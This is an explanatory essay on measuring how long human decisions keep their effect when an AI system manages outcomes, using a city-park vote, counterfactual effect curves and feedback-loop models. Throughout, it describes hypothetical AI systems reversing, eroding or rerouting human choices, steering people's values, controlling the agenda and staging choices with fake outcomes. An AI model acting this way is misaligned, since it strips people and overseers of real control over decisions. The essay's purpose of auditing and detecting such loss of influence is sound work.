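# How long human choices keep making a difference when an AI can reverse, erode or reroute them

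## What it means for a human choice to make a difference, and why the date matters

When people let an AI system run something, such as a budget, a building or a body of software, their decisions can take effect at once and still stop mattering later. The system keeps acting after they have turned to other things, and its later actions can preserve, erode or undo the result of a decision. Several fields bear on how long human choices keep their effect. Philosophers of causation ask what it means for one event to depend on another. Political scientists ask how having power differs from merely getting one's way. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, ask whether people could gradually lose their influence over events while still holding elections and giving instructions.

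Suppose a city's residents vote to turn an empty city-owned plot into a park rather than build housing on it. An AI system that runs the city's land and budget opens the park within a month. Five years later, a block of flats stands on the plot, just as it would have if the residents had voted for housing.

A month after the vote, it is natural to say that the residents decided what happened to the plot, but it is much harder to say so after five years.

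### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

A choice makes a difference to an outcome if a different choice would have changed the outcome or made it less likely. Philosophers have long used this idea. David Lewis described a cause as something that makes "a difference from what would have happened without it", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his 1973 analysis in *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. Epidemiologists and econometricians often use broadly the same idea.

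The counterfactual test applies this to a particular choice by comparing two copies of the city. They are identical until the clerk announces the result, with the same plot, money and residents, and the same AI system with the same instructions. The park wins in one copy and housing wins in the other. Both cities then carry on, and if the two plots differ on a given date, the vote made a difference on that date.

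The two cities need to match only at the moment of choice. Whatever the AI system does afterwards in response to the result is part of the vote's effect, so the comparison should not hold the system's behaviour fixed. A park win should be compared with a housing win rather than with no vote at all. Without a vote, the city might have leased the plot as a car park for decades. Holding the vote would then have changed what stands there in year five, even though it made no difference by then which side won.

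A vote can also make a difference that the voters didn't want. Although the park lasts only a few years, it might permanently raise rents on the next street. That would be a lasting effect of the vote but not a directed effect, which is one in the direction that the chooser intended.

### Getting what one chose without having decided it

If the park is still there in year five, that alone doesn't show that the residents decided the matter. The political theorist Brian Barry explained why in a 1980 article on whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) reports that Barry defined luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying" and decisiveness as the amount that trying adds to that probability. Success is the sum of the two. If the AI system would build a park with 90 percent probability even after a housing win, and with 95 percent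 probability after a park win, then only five points of the supporters' 95 percent chance of success come from the vote.

*Success versus decisiveness* (2004), a paper on voting rules, gives Barry's sum an exact form. For a voter $i$, a voting rule $W$ and a probability distribution $p$ over the possible patterns of votes,

$$\Omega_i(W,p) = \Phi_i(W,p) + \Lambda_i(W,p)$$

where $\Omega$ is the probability that the voter gets the result she voted for, $\Phi$ the probability that she gets it and her vote was crucial, and $\Lambda$ the probability that she gets it and her vote was not. Take three voters deciding by simple majority. If all eight patterns of yes and no are equally likely, each voter gets her result in six of the eight and casts the deciding vote in four, so her success is 3/4, her decisiveness 1/2 and her luck 1/4. Now let the three always agree. Each gets her result every time,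 and none of them is ever decisive, since the other two would have carried it without her.

Many theorists had conflated the two notions, partly because each number determines the other when all voting patterns are equally likely ($2\Omega = 1 + \Phi$). *Success versus decisiveness* proves that this relation holds for every voting rule only under that distribution. So a high rate of success is weak evidence of decisiveness whenever the voters' wishes are correlated. An AI planner whose plans usually match what residents want is much like the two voters who always agree with the third.

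Barry also held that an actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome. If Mexico's interests are closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, but no more powerful. We therefore learn about the residents' power from the votes that go against what the AI system would have done anyway. *Between Power and Luck* (Selck and Steunenberg, 2004) applies the distinction to a real institution. It compares what the European Parliament wanted from EU legislation with what it got, and finds both luck and, under the co-decision procedure, real influence.

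Lukes and Haglund object to this use of luck, and mainly criticise Keith Dowding, who extended Barry's idea to groups that are "systematically lucky" because society's structure favours them. A single match between someone's interests and an outcome may be luck, as with a lottery win, but Lukes and Haglund think that a match which recurs year after year needs an explanation, and that the explanation usually lies in earlier exercises of power. They complain that Dowding's use of luck "abstracts from time". That seems right, and it applies to the park. If the AI system favours parks because residents voted for green space ten years ago, the match between its plans and their wishes is partly their own earlier doing. Under a test that considers only this year's vote, the whole match would count as luck.

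### What a check on one date misses

The opposite mistake is to credit people with a decision whose effects don't last. Here is the plot in the two copies of the city.

| Date | After a park win | After a housing win | Does the vote make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Empty | Empty | No |
| One month | Park | Building site | Yes |
| Three years | Park | Flats | Yes |
| Five years | Flats | Flats | No |

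An inspector who visits only after a month will report that the residents got their way. One who visits only in the first week, or only in year five, will find no effect. None of these visits shows that the vote gave the residents a park for a few years. Showing that requires the effect curve, which is the size of the difference at each later date. Whether an effect that fades was enough for control is a separate dispute.

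The inspector also sees only one of the two cities. Flats in year five show that the plot has changed, but the vote may still have an effect, because after a housing win the plot might by then have held a school. Similarly, a park that survives to year five doesn't show that the vote still matters, because the AI system might have turned the flats into a park by then if housing had won. In that case the park's supporters were lucky in Barry's sense, since they would have had a park in year five whichever way the vote went.

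### How the difference goes away

In a reversal, an AI acts to restore the outcome that would have occurred without the choice. In the park's third year, the system closes the park and orders the flats to be built because it still counts the plot towards its housing target.

In drift, a choice or instruction gradually loses its force without any single act that cancels it. Each annual plan gives the old vote slightly less weight, so a path becomes an access road, a lawn becomes a first row of flats, and by year five the park is gone.

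When a choice is rerouted, it stays formally in force, but something else decides the outcome it was meant to settle. For example, the land register still lists the plot as a park, but flats are built on it under a series of temporary building permits.

All of these end with flats in both cities, so an auditor can't tell them apart by comparing the two plots. The auditor also needs a record of what the system did and which decisions formally stood. That record has to include omissions, because a system that stops paying for the park's upkeep has helped to end the park. Lukes and Haglund see no reason in principle to leave failures to act out of an account of power, provided that acting was feasible and someone could fairly be held responsible for the failure.

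In a revision, the human choosers themselves change the outcome later. If the residents vote again in year three and pick housing, the flats in year five look the same as those that follow a reversal, but they are there because the residents chose them. We can check this by applying the counterfactual test to the second vote and asking whether the park would have stayed if it had won again. If the flats would have been built either way, the second vote was not a revision.

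Cases where an AI has influenced the second vote are harder. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, describes "agenda control", in which an AI shapes the options that people see without casting a vote. A second ballot that offered the residents a choice between two designs for flats would pass the test because the designs would differ, but it would be a poor example of people changing their minds about the park.

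### Where the worry comes from

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without any sudden takeover by AI. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them, both deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and unintentionally, because these systems need human work. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep their cooperation, and human soldiers can refuse orders. If AI replaces most of this work, these systems no longer need people, and voting loses much of the pressure that backed it. The paper points to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

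Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't count on the state, the economy and the culture to keep one another in check, because their influence on one another doesn't inherently favour human interests. Companies that profit from AI can lobby the state, for example, and a state that distributes the wealth from AI to its citizens gains leverage over them. Society as a whole can drift away from human interests even if no AI seeks power and each system does what its local instructions require. In one of their milder scenarios, people still vote for what they prefer, but the high-level decisions "are disconnected from citizens and even politicians".

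For the park, this would mean that the ballots continue but their effects get smaller or shorter. That is an inference from the argument. Kulveit and colleagues offer scenarios and historical parallels but do not measure how long any decision lasted, and they list measuring human influence as future work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their power. The assumption matters because a slow process leaves more time for something to interrupt it.

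Boudreaux also expects no clear moment of loss. Each decision to delegate something to an AI may make sense, but thousands of them could together leave no human deciding anything. Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon have modelled decision-making groups with both human and AI members. RAND now plans "agency audits" of new AI models, and Boudreaux wants to track trends such as how often people override an AI's recommendation.

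*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that even an AI that does what its users intend can leave them with less control. People's intentions can change, and it may be easier for an AI to satisfy them by steering people towards simpler wants than by solving their harder problems. In the paper's simulations, an AI that can affect people's values changes those values drastically even when its influence is ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. These toy models show that the mechanism is possible but give little evidence of how common it would be.

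Mitelut and colleagues' discussion of the feeling of control is probably more useful for the park. On the leading theories they review, people feel in control when the result they observe matches the one they expected, in some cases within about a second. Residents who vote for a park and walk through its gates a month later get that match. Nothing requires them to check again in year five, so they could easily still feel that they decided the matter after the park is gone.

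The worry is greatest with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. In the online essay *Free to Optimize*, such an AI forecasts that someone will earn $999,750. It wants her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250. On one way of counting, she made 99.975 percent of the money herself. But if the AI had foreseen that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million. Help of this kind "optimizes away the links between the desirable outcome and your own choices". An AI that gave her a million regardless and let her earn $999,750 on top would help her more and interfere less, because every dollar she earned would add to her total.

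One fair objection, which the essay also raises, is that the AI has already left by the time she starts work, so if she slacks off she really will end up with $250. This exposes a gap in the counterfactual test. The test holds everything fixed at the moment of choice, including the $250, and so finds that her choice has a large effect. It would detect an AI that waited and topped her up afterwards, but to detect one that adjusts in advance, the comparison has to include what the AI would have done if its forecast had been different.

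The forum post *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?* goes further and suggests that even a well-meaning superintelligence might stage situations where people deliberate in earnest over choices with "fake" outcomes. Some of the replies disagree, arguing that designers could give the AI the goal of leaving people as much actual control as possible, or that the AI could have some slack in its preferences, so that it does not push for the best outcome in every human decision. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* adds that people do not lose agency over an action merely because something else foresees it or carries it out.

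That seems correct, and it makes the AI's goal the issue rather than its knowledge. The residents' vote would still decide what stands on the plot if the AI predicted it perfectly but would accept either a park or flats. If the AI has its own goal for the plot and can achieve it, the residents can change only what stands there until it does.

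## How to test a choice at several later dates

To say how much power the residents had over the plot, we need to give both the date of the vote and the date on which someone looks at the plot. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, the political philosopher Pablo Gilabert says that people have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. A footnote adds that they can have this power at one time, $t_1$, over an outcome at the same or a later time, $t_n$. So on the day of the vote, the residents may have a great deal of power over what stands on the plot a month later and almost none over what stands there five years later.

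When the two dates are far apart, it becomes less clear what having power means. Alvin Goldman's *Toward a theory of social power* (1972) set out a theory meant for asking precise questions about power, such as how far an elite dominates a country. David Braybrooke objected that the theory implied Richard Nixon had the power in 1940 to nominate Warren Burger as Chief Justice some thirty years later, and that a twelve-year-old in the early 1970s might already have the power to hit the first home run of the 1990 season. According to Goldman's *Power, time, and cost* (1974), Braybrooke thought that Nixon and the boy may have been able to acquire these powers but did not have them yet.

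Probably nothing Nixon could have done in 1940 would have settled the nomination, because it depended on decades of further choices. The residents would be in a similar position if they could keep the park only by voting for it again every spring. They might well have a park in year five, but this year's vote would not have secured it. A test of one choice doesn't have to settle the dispute between Goldman and Braybrooke, since it only has to compare the futures that follow from that choice and from its alternative.

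### Putting a number on the difference

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured this as the probability that B does it if A takes some action, minus the probability if A doesn't. Suppose the US Senate will raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for it on television, and with probability 0.1 if he doesn't. The President's power over that vote, by that means, is 0.3. Dahl also imagines a student who has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his teacher leaves the chance at 1 percent, so the teacher has no power over him by asking. A threat to fail him raises it to 99 percent, which gives the teacher a power of 0.98.

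Dahl requires some delay between the act and the response, but his formula has only one response in it. The effect curve repeats the subtraction at every later date:

$$D(t) = P(O_t \mid \text{choice set to } a) - P(O_t \mid \text{choice set to } b)$$

Here $a$ is the option the choosers picked, $b$ is the alternative, and $O_t$ is the event that the chosen outcome holds at time $t$ after the choice. Both terms are probabilities of that same outcome, so for the residents they are the probability of a park after a park win and the probability of a park after a housing win. $D(t)$ is 1 if there is always a park after a park win and never one after a housing win. It is 0 if a park is equally likely either way, and negative if a park win makes a park less likely.

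The words "set to" mean that the test compares two copies of the same city, one with the vote set to parks and the other with it set to housing. Comparing different cities that happened to vote for parks or housing would be a mistake. Cities that vote for parks may have cheaper land, or an AI system that already favours green space, and they would then have more parks in year five even if the votes had done nothing.

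### The park in a hundred pairs of cities

One pair of cities is enough only if everything after the vote follows a fixed course. A real AI system would respond to building costs, wet summers and other things nobody can predict, so the same vote could lead to a park in one run and flats in the next. Suppose instead that an auditor runs a hundred pairs of cities and counts the parks on three dates.

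| Date | Parks after a park win | Parks after a housing win | $D(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 98 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0.96 |
| One year | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.30 |
| Five years | 52 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.02 |

At one year the park's supporters have a 70 percent chance of having it. In Barry's terms, 40 of those percentage points are luck and 30 come from the vote. At five years their chance is still slightly better than even, but nearly all of it is luck.

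Between one month and one year, the effect of the vote shrinks because the number of parks falls by 28 where the park won and rises by 38 where housing won. More than half of the loss therefore comes from the cities where housing won, which the residents never see. A resident who knew only that 70 percent of the parks survive their first year would think the vote had kept most of its effect, when it has lost about two thirds.

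With a hundred runs on each side, chance can easily move the five-year figure by 0.14 in either direction, so the auditor can't distinguish 0.02 from zero or from 0.15. Reducing that margin to 0.02 would take about 4,800 runs on each side. The one-year figure has a margin of about 0.13, so it is clearly above zero, though it could be 0.2 or 0.4.

The vote can also still matter when $D(t)$ is small. If both cities in a pair have the same weather and the same building costs, the auditor can compare what happened in each pair. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, 50 have a park in both cities, 48 have one in neither, and 2 have one only after a park win. The vote then changes what stands on the plot in only 2 pairs. But the totals would be the same if 27 pairs had a park in both cities, 25 in neither, 25 only after a park win and 23 only after a housing win. The vote would then change what stands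 on the plot in 48 pairs, but almost as often against the winning side as for it. $D(t)$ is 0.02 in both cases because it measures how much the vote helps people get what they chose, and it helps only slightly in each.

### Describing the outcome before looking

Any act leaves some trace. Five years after a vote for a park, the city's archive has different vote counts and the AI system's logs have different entries than if the park had lost. Even if flats have replaced the park, there may still be tree roots under them. An auditor who defines the outcome as the exact state of the plot, including any roots, will find that the vote makes all the difference at any date.

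Philosophers of causation have the same problem. In *Causation As Influence* (2000), David Lewis considers someone who takes poison after a large meal. If the food slows the poison, the death, described precisely enough, depends on the meal as well as the poison. If we describe an event even more precisely, almost everything that came before it counts as a cause, including the gravity of a distant planet. Lewis replies that we may neglect negligible differences, much as we call a box empty when it has a little dust in it.

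Before an audit's runs begin, someone has to decide what is negligible. The park's outcome might be "at least four fifths of the plot is open to the public as green space". That ignores tree roots and archives. It also ignores the land register, so a park that exists only on paper doesn't count. A description can also be too coarse. If the outcome is "the city is using the plot", $D(t)$ will be zero from the first month, whatever the residents voted for.

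Writing the description down in advance also stops the auditor from searching for a favourable one. Suppose the vote no longer has an effect, and the auditor checks twenty unrelated features of the city, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The chance of finding at least one apparent effect is 64 percent.

Gilabert holds that a person can exercise power in bringing about an outcome even if someone else would otherwise have brought it about. His condition is that the outcome would not otherwise have arisen "in the exact same way", where the description of the way includes that person's exercise of power. This may work as a definition of exercising power, but it would make the test useless. A park that exists because the residents voted for it can't exist without their vote, so under that description the vote would make a difference for as long as the park stood, even if the AI system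 would have built an identical one the same week.

Still, people can reasonably care about how an outcome is reached. Gilabert borrows the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between a final result and a result that includes the process leading to it. If the residents want the park to come from their own decision rather than from the AI system as a gift, the auditor can list that as a second outcome and report it separately.

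### Checking that the effect goes the right way

Dahl gives an example of an effect in the wrong direction. Whenever a father asks his son to stay at home on Saturday and mow the lawn, the son goes swimming, but if the father says nothing, the son stays at home. The probability that the son stays is 0 after the request and 1 without it, so the father's power is −1. Dahl calls this "negative power" and admits that people do not ordinarily think of such an effect as power. An auditor who measured the size of the effect but not its direction would mistake it for complete control.

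In Dahl's formula, the researcher decides which responses count as positive, and can base that decision on what the person with power intends but doesn't have to. A test of human choices must use that intention. Barry included it in his definition of power, quoted by Lukes and Haglund, as a person's ability to change outcomes "in the direction he desires".

An ability also gives a person more control when they know what the act would bring about. In *Robustness and Up-to-us-ness*, Simon Kittle (2017) describes a man who flips a light switch and thereby heats a tungsten filament to about 2,500 degrees, without knowing that the filament is tungsten. In one sense he is able to heat tungsten, but Kittle thinks this kind of ability gives little control, if any. Once the father has noticed the pattern, he can keep his son at home by saying nothing. Residents who can see that their votes backfire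 could similarly vote against what they want, though a ballot that works only in this way is not much use to them.

The direction also depends on what the voters were trying to achieve. Suppose that in year five every plot where the park won has a school, and every plot where housing won has a block of flats. $D(t)$ is then 0 for people who wanted a park, but 1 for people who voted for the park only to stop the flats. The auditor may not be able to tell from the ballot paper which of these most voters wanted, and so may have to report both values.

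### Letting the AI respond

Freezing the AI system's land-use decisions one month after the vote would hide any feedback that cancels the vote's effect, along with any slower loss of that effect. In this example, the system's later decisions removed the effect. If an auditor froze them so that only the vote differed between the two cities, as is good practice in most experiments, the counts would stay at 98 and 2, and $D(t)$ at five years would come out as 0.96 instead of 0.02.

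After the clerk announces the result, the auditor should not interfere with the AI system or the people in either city. If residents in the park city would protest when the bulldozers arrived, and their protest would save the park, then the protest is part of how the vote keeps its effect.

A large $D(t)$ does not show who was behind the choice. Dahl imagines a company in which the president announces new policies and the top officials always comply, but the head of sales had first proposed each one to the president. The president's announcements make a large difference, since the officials would also have obeyed different ones. To find out who runs the company, we would have to vary what the head of sales proposes and see whether the announcements change. We can do the same for the city by giving residents one of two briefings from the AI system before the vote and treating the vote as the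 outcome.

### Choices that only change when something happens

Suppose the AI system was going to turn the plot into a park in year three whatever the residents decided, and their vote for a park only made it open sooner. On a simple counterfactual account, the vote did not cause the park, because there would have been one anyway. L. A. Paul tried to fix this in a 1998 paper, *Keeping Track of the Time*. In the passage that Lewis quotes, an event depends causally on a second event if, without the second, the first "would not have occurred at all or would have occurred later". Under this rule, the vote is a cause of the park because it made the park open sooner.

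But the rule as worded leaves out delays. If a park win puts off a block of flats from year one to year four, the flats would have gone up earlier without it, so the vote doesn't count as a cause of when they were built. Lewis saw no reason to treat delaying an event differently from hastening it. He preferred to say that the event would have happened at a different time, and reports that Paul agreed. He also counted differences in the manner of an event, which led him to the cases of the dinner and the distant planet. He thought people hesitate over delays because a delay often causes a later version of an event by preventing an earlier one, and those who overlook that it can do both tend to say only that it prevented the event.

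An auditor with the whole effect curve doesn't have to decide which of these changes deserve the name of cause. In both examples, $D(t)$ is high for about three years and zero afterwards. Adding up the curve gives the length of the change:

$$\int_0^T D(t)\,dt = \text{expected extra time with a park, up to time } T$$

This holds because $D(t)$ is the extra probability of a park at each moment, and adding up those probabilities over time gives the average extra time with a park. For the hundred pairs of cities, joining the values at the three dates with straight lines gives about 1.2 extra years with a park out of five. That figure describes the vote's effect more fairly than the 0.96 at the start or the 0.02 at the end, although three dates are too few to determine the shape of the curve.

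Death is the clearest case of an outcome that can be hastened or delayed but not prevented. Lewis mentions the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly, who would have died eventually if nobody had hanged him. If the outcome is "Kelly is dead", then his hanging in 1880 makes no difference by 1980. But the hanging did shorten his life, so an auditor who finds no difference on the last date checked can't conclude that a choice never made one.

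### Outcomes that would have come anyway

A backup cause is harder to deal with. In an example Lewis discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy broke the bottle, even though a minute later it would have been in pieces with or without her throw.

In the city, the AI system might keep a park plan in reserve and use it at once if housing wins. If the park wins, the vote starts the work and the reserve plan goes unused. The city gets a park either way, so $D(t)$ is zero at every date, even though the vote caused the park in the second case. Lewis would look for small differences between how Suzy broke the bottle and how Billy would have broken it, but this is little help to an auditor who has agreed to ignore small differences. A better approach is to repeat the test with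 the reserve plan switched off.

| Reserve plan | Parks after a park win | Parks after a housing win | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 |
| Off | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1 |

The test with the plan off shows that a vote can produce a park, but with the plan on, the residents would get a park however they voted. Only the result with the plan on belongs in the effect curve, because the plan is on in the city where they actually live. If the auditor switched off every backup and reported the 1, he or she would be crediting the residents with deciding the use of a plot that was going to become a park anyway.

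Kittle's account of what it means for something to be "up to us" supports this. Kittle argues that a state of affairs on a particular date, such as a stone lying on the grass, is up to me only if I can both bring it about and prevent it. By that standard, the plot is not up to the residents.

For a person's own actions, Kittle requires only that the person can refrain, which is a weaker condition. He is responding to a long debate about cases like one in which Jones sets off a bomb by phone while Black secretly watches, ready to take over Jones's brain if he shows any sign of backing out. Jones goes ahead on his own, so Black never intervenes. Whatever we conclude about Jones's responsibility, the distinction is useful for the city, because voting for a park can be entirely the residents' own act even when they don't control the state of the plot.

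Sometimes two possible causes operate together and neither interrupts the other. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers, who obey the senior officer when orders conflict, advance. They would have advanced even if either officer had kept silent. Lewis concludes that the major's order caused the advance and the sergeant's did not, but showing this requires conflicting orders, because silencing the officers one at a time changes nothing. This is a further reason to compare a park win with a housing win and not with a cancelled vote. If the AI system would choose a park on its own, cancelling the vote will lead to a park whether the system obeys the residents or ignores them. After a housing win, the system will choose housing if it obeys them and a park if it ignores them.

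### Replaying the work of AI agents

Researchers can rewind an AI agent that works inside a simulation, which they can't do with a city. In *ReplayRCA*, a study from October 2026, Canale and Soulis (2026) rewound agents that handle refunds, product recalls and stock for an imaginary online shop. They tested whether another AI model can find the decisive mistake in a failed run and repair it with a single action. At the end of each task, a program compares the shop's records with the correct ones, down to the cent.

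The model reads the full record of the failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action for it. The software then re-executes the agent's recorded actions up to that step and confirms that every response from the shop's system matches the original exactly. It carries out the new action, and the original agent continues alone until it finishes or runs out of steps. The researchers repeat this continuation five times. They also run five placebo continuations from the same step, in which the agent's original action stands. Any free-text explanation in the new action disappears before the software carries it out, so the model can't slip the agent a set of instructions. The score is

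$$\hat{\rho}(s,a') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} Y_j(s,a') - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} Y_j(s,a_s)$$

where $s$ is the step, $a'$ the new action, $a_s$ the agent's own action, $k$ the number of continuations (five), and $Y$ is 1 if the agent ends up succeeding and 0 if it fails.

The placebo runs matter because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try. When Canale and Soulis restarted the failed runs at random steps and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. Without the subtraction, a model that did nothing would have seemed to repair more than a quarter of the failures, but its score after the subtraction was −0.6 points, which is zero apart from noise.

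An auditor could easily make the same mistake with the park. Suppose the residents of the real city voted for a park and still have it in year five. The auditor reruns only the housing win, finds 50 parks in 100 runs, and concludes that the vote raised the chance of a park from 50 to 100 percent. Rerunning the park win 100 times as well would produce 52 parks, so the vote raised the chance by only 2 points, and the real city was lucky to still have its park.

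The main results come from 62 failed runs with an average of 66 steps. The agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at each task, and it rarely recovered when the researchers restarted it without a change. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points with its single actions, with a 95 percent interval from 40 to 63. No two of the models differed significantly after a correction for the number of comparisons, so its first place means little. One well-chosen action can clearly change the outcome of a long task, even when the agent does everything after it alone.

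A badly chosen action can also make things worse. In one 44-step run, most of the models replaced the email that the agent sent to a customer at step 43. With seven of these replacements, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five placebo runs, a directed effect of +80 points. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The agent then failed in all five continuations, compared with three successes in five placebo runs from that step, a directed effect of −60 points.

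When the researchers forced GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the stronger models, to act at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, from 45.2 to 28.1. Late actions can still work well. Across all the models, the 117 proposals for which a model freely chose the last step scored highest, at +90.4 points, because those runs were missing only one final action. Proposals in the first quarter of a run scored +47.1, and those in the third quarter +26.8. Since the models chose different steps for different failures, these figures don't show how an effect changes with the time left in a run.

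A second experiment comes closer to that question. The supervising model watches during the run, without knowing how it will end, and may replace one irreversible action before it happens. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol scored only 30.6 points in this role. It tended to step in early, and 81 percent of its actions made the agent look something up, compared with 41 to 48 percent for the other supervisors. Canale and Soulis point out that this leaves the later decision to the agent, which can repeat its mistake. The effect may have faded, but the scores don't show whether the agent used the information for a while and then lost track of it or never used it at all.

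*ReplayRCA* implements the counterfactual test but does not yet test whether human influence lasts. AI models, not people, chose the interventions. The agents failed unintentionally and had no goal of their own that a correction would block. The refunds, cancellations and emails were irreversible, so an agent could not have undone a correct one later. One small model also produced 41 of the 62 failures.

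Most importantly for the effect curve, the program scored only the final state of the shop, so each intervention gives only one point of $D(t)$. The researchers could get the rest of the curve by saving the shop's records after every later step and subtracting the placebo runs at the same step. They would also need people to choose the actions, and tasks in which the agent can undo those actions.

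## Reversal: how an AI returns an outcome to its own target

An AI system can undo a vote without any information about it. It can do this with what engineers call a feedback loop, made up of a target for some outcome, a measurement of that outcome, and a way to change it. Suppose the city's AI system has a target for the share of the budget that goes to parks. Once a year it reads the accounts, subtracts the target from the actual share, and moves the share in the next budget part of the way back toward the target.

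Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, describes such a loop as having two inputs, the reference (the system's goal) and the disturbance (whatever else moves the outcome). If the residents can change only the budget, their vote enters the loop as a disturbance, like inflation or storm damage, and the system will counteract it. If they can change the reference, the same system will maintain the result of their vote for as long as it runs.

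### How fast a vote fades

Suppose a vote lifts park spending 8 percentage points above the AI's target, and the system removes a quarter of the gap each year. If the vote had failed, spending would have stayed on target, so the gap is also the effect curve, measured here in budget points instead of probabilities. It runs 8, 6, 4.5, 3.4, and in general

$$D(t) = 8 \times 0.75^{t}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.75} \approx 2.4 \text{ years}$$

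where $t_{1/2}$ is the half-life, the time the effect takes to fall to half its size.

The half-life depends on the system's rate of correction, not on the size of the increase voters approve. An 8-point increase stays above one point for about 7.2 years, and a 16-point increase does so for 9.6 years, only one half-life longer. Over all later years, the 8-point increase gives the parks a total of 32 points of extra spending, equal to four years of the full increase.

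### Pushes that continue

That vote raised the budget once. The residents might instead create a permanent levy that pays 8 points into the parks every year. Suppose the AI system can't change the levy but can cut the ordinary parks budget. The amount of the levy's effect that survives then depends on how the system calculates its cut.

With proportional correction, the system sets the cut afresh each year, as a fixed multiple $k$ of the gap that remains. If $k$ is one third, spending settles 6 points above the target, because the cut is then 2 points, and 2 is a third of 6. For a levy of size $d$, the remaining gap is

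$$\text{gap} = \frac{d}{1+k}$$

A more forceful system with $k = 3$ would leave a gap of 2 points, and one with $k = 9$ would leave 0.8. No finite $k$ closes the gap completely, because with no gap there would be no cut, and the levy would push spending up again.

A system that accumulates past error doesn't have this limit. Each year it keeps its earlier cuts and adds a new one equal to a quarter of the current gap. When the gap reaches zero, the accumulated cuts still cancel the levy.

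| Years after the levy starts | Gap with a fresh cut each year | Gap when earlier cuts stay in force |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

An auditor who checks after one year can't tell the two systems apart. After ten years, the levy is still law and residents still pay it under both systems, but they have kept three quarters of what they voted for under one and almost nothing under the other. The latter has moved money from the ordinary parks budget to something else, so the vote still affects the city but no longer the parks.

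### Perfect adaptation

Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, study this pattern in general. A variable shows perfect adaptation if it responds to a lasting outside change and then returns to its old value while the change is still in place. They use the counterfactual test to define a response: a variable responds if it differs between two identical copies of a system after someone changes the input to one of them.

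Their simplest example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. If someone widens the drain, water flows out faster at first. The level then falls, the pressure at the drain falls with it, and the outflow slows until it matches the inflow again. The equation for the water level explains why:

$$\dot{X}_D(t) = U_1\,\bigl(X_I(t) - X_O(t)\bigr)$$

Here $X_D$ is the level, $X_I$ the inflow, $X_O$ the outflow and $U_1$ a positive constant. The level can stop changing only when outflow equals inflow, however wide the drain is. The level adds up past differences between the two flows, much as the AI system adds up its past cuts. In their model, doubling the size of the drain halves the level permanently.

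To find such cases without simulating them, Blom and Mooij draw two graphs from a model's equations. The first shows what affects what while the system is still changing, and the second shows the same once it has settled. They prove that a variable adapts perfectly if a path leads to it from the outside change in the first graph but not in the second. The proof assumes that the equations have unique solutions, that effects along a path don't happen to cancel exactly, and that the system does settle. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An enzyme reaction they analyse adapts perfectly but fails the condition until they rewrite its equations.

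Reversal is a serious problem for anyone inferring causes from long-run data. A researcher who compares cities ten years after some adopted a parks levy would find almost no relation between the levy and park spending, even though the levy raised spending considerably for the first few years.

Data collected after a system has settled can make an effect look like a cause. In a textbook chain of proteins in living cells, RAF activates MEK, which activates ERK. Blom and Mooij simulated this chain with feedback from ERK to the start and weakened MEK's activity in some runs. When they gave the settled values to a standard algorithm for finding causes, its output showed MEK causing RAF. In measurements from real cells, blocking MEK did raise RAF, which a one-way chain can't explain, but the full pattern that misleads the algorithm did not appear.

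The most direct remedy they describe is to change the input and record the variables over time, which means measuring the effect curve. If only settled data are available, a researcher can interfere with the process thought to set a variable. If the variable still settles at its earlier value, the system is capable of perfect adaptation under their conditions.

### Pushing a quantity to see whether something holds it

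The control theorist William Powers had applied a similar idea to the study of behaviour. Powers (2007) uses "control" only for acting on something to bring it to a predetermined state and keep it there, not for merely influencing it. His test for a controlled variable is to predict how far a push would move some quantity if nothing opposed it, then push and compare. If the quantity moves much less than predicted, something is probably holding it. When an 8-point levy raises park spending by only 6 points, 2 points are missing, and after ten years of accumulating correction nearly all 8 are missing.

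Pushing spending both up and down also reveals the target, because spending will return to the same level each time. That level may differ from the one in the system's documentation. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, discusses experiments in which a volunteer has to hold a cursor next to a mark on a screen. The volunteer could just as easily hold it a fixed distance away. The experimenter would then see a persistent error, even though the volunteer was doing exactly what he or she intended.

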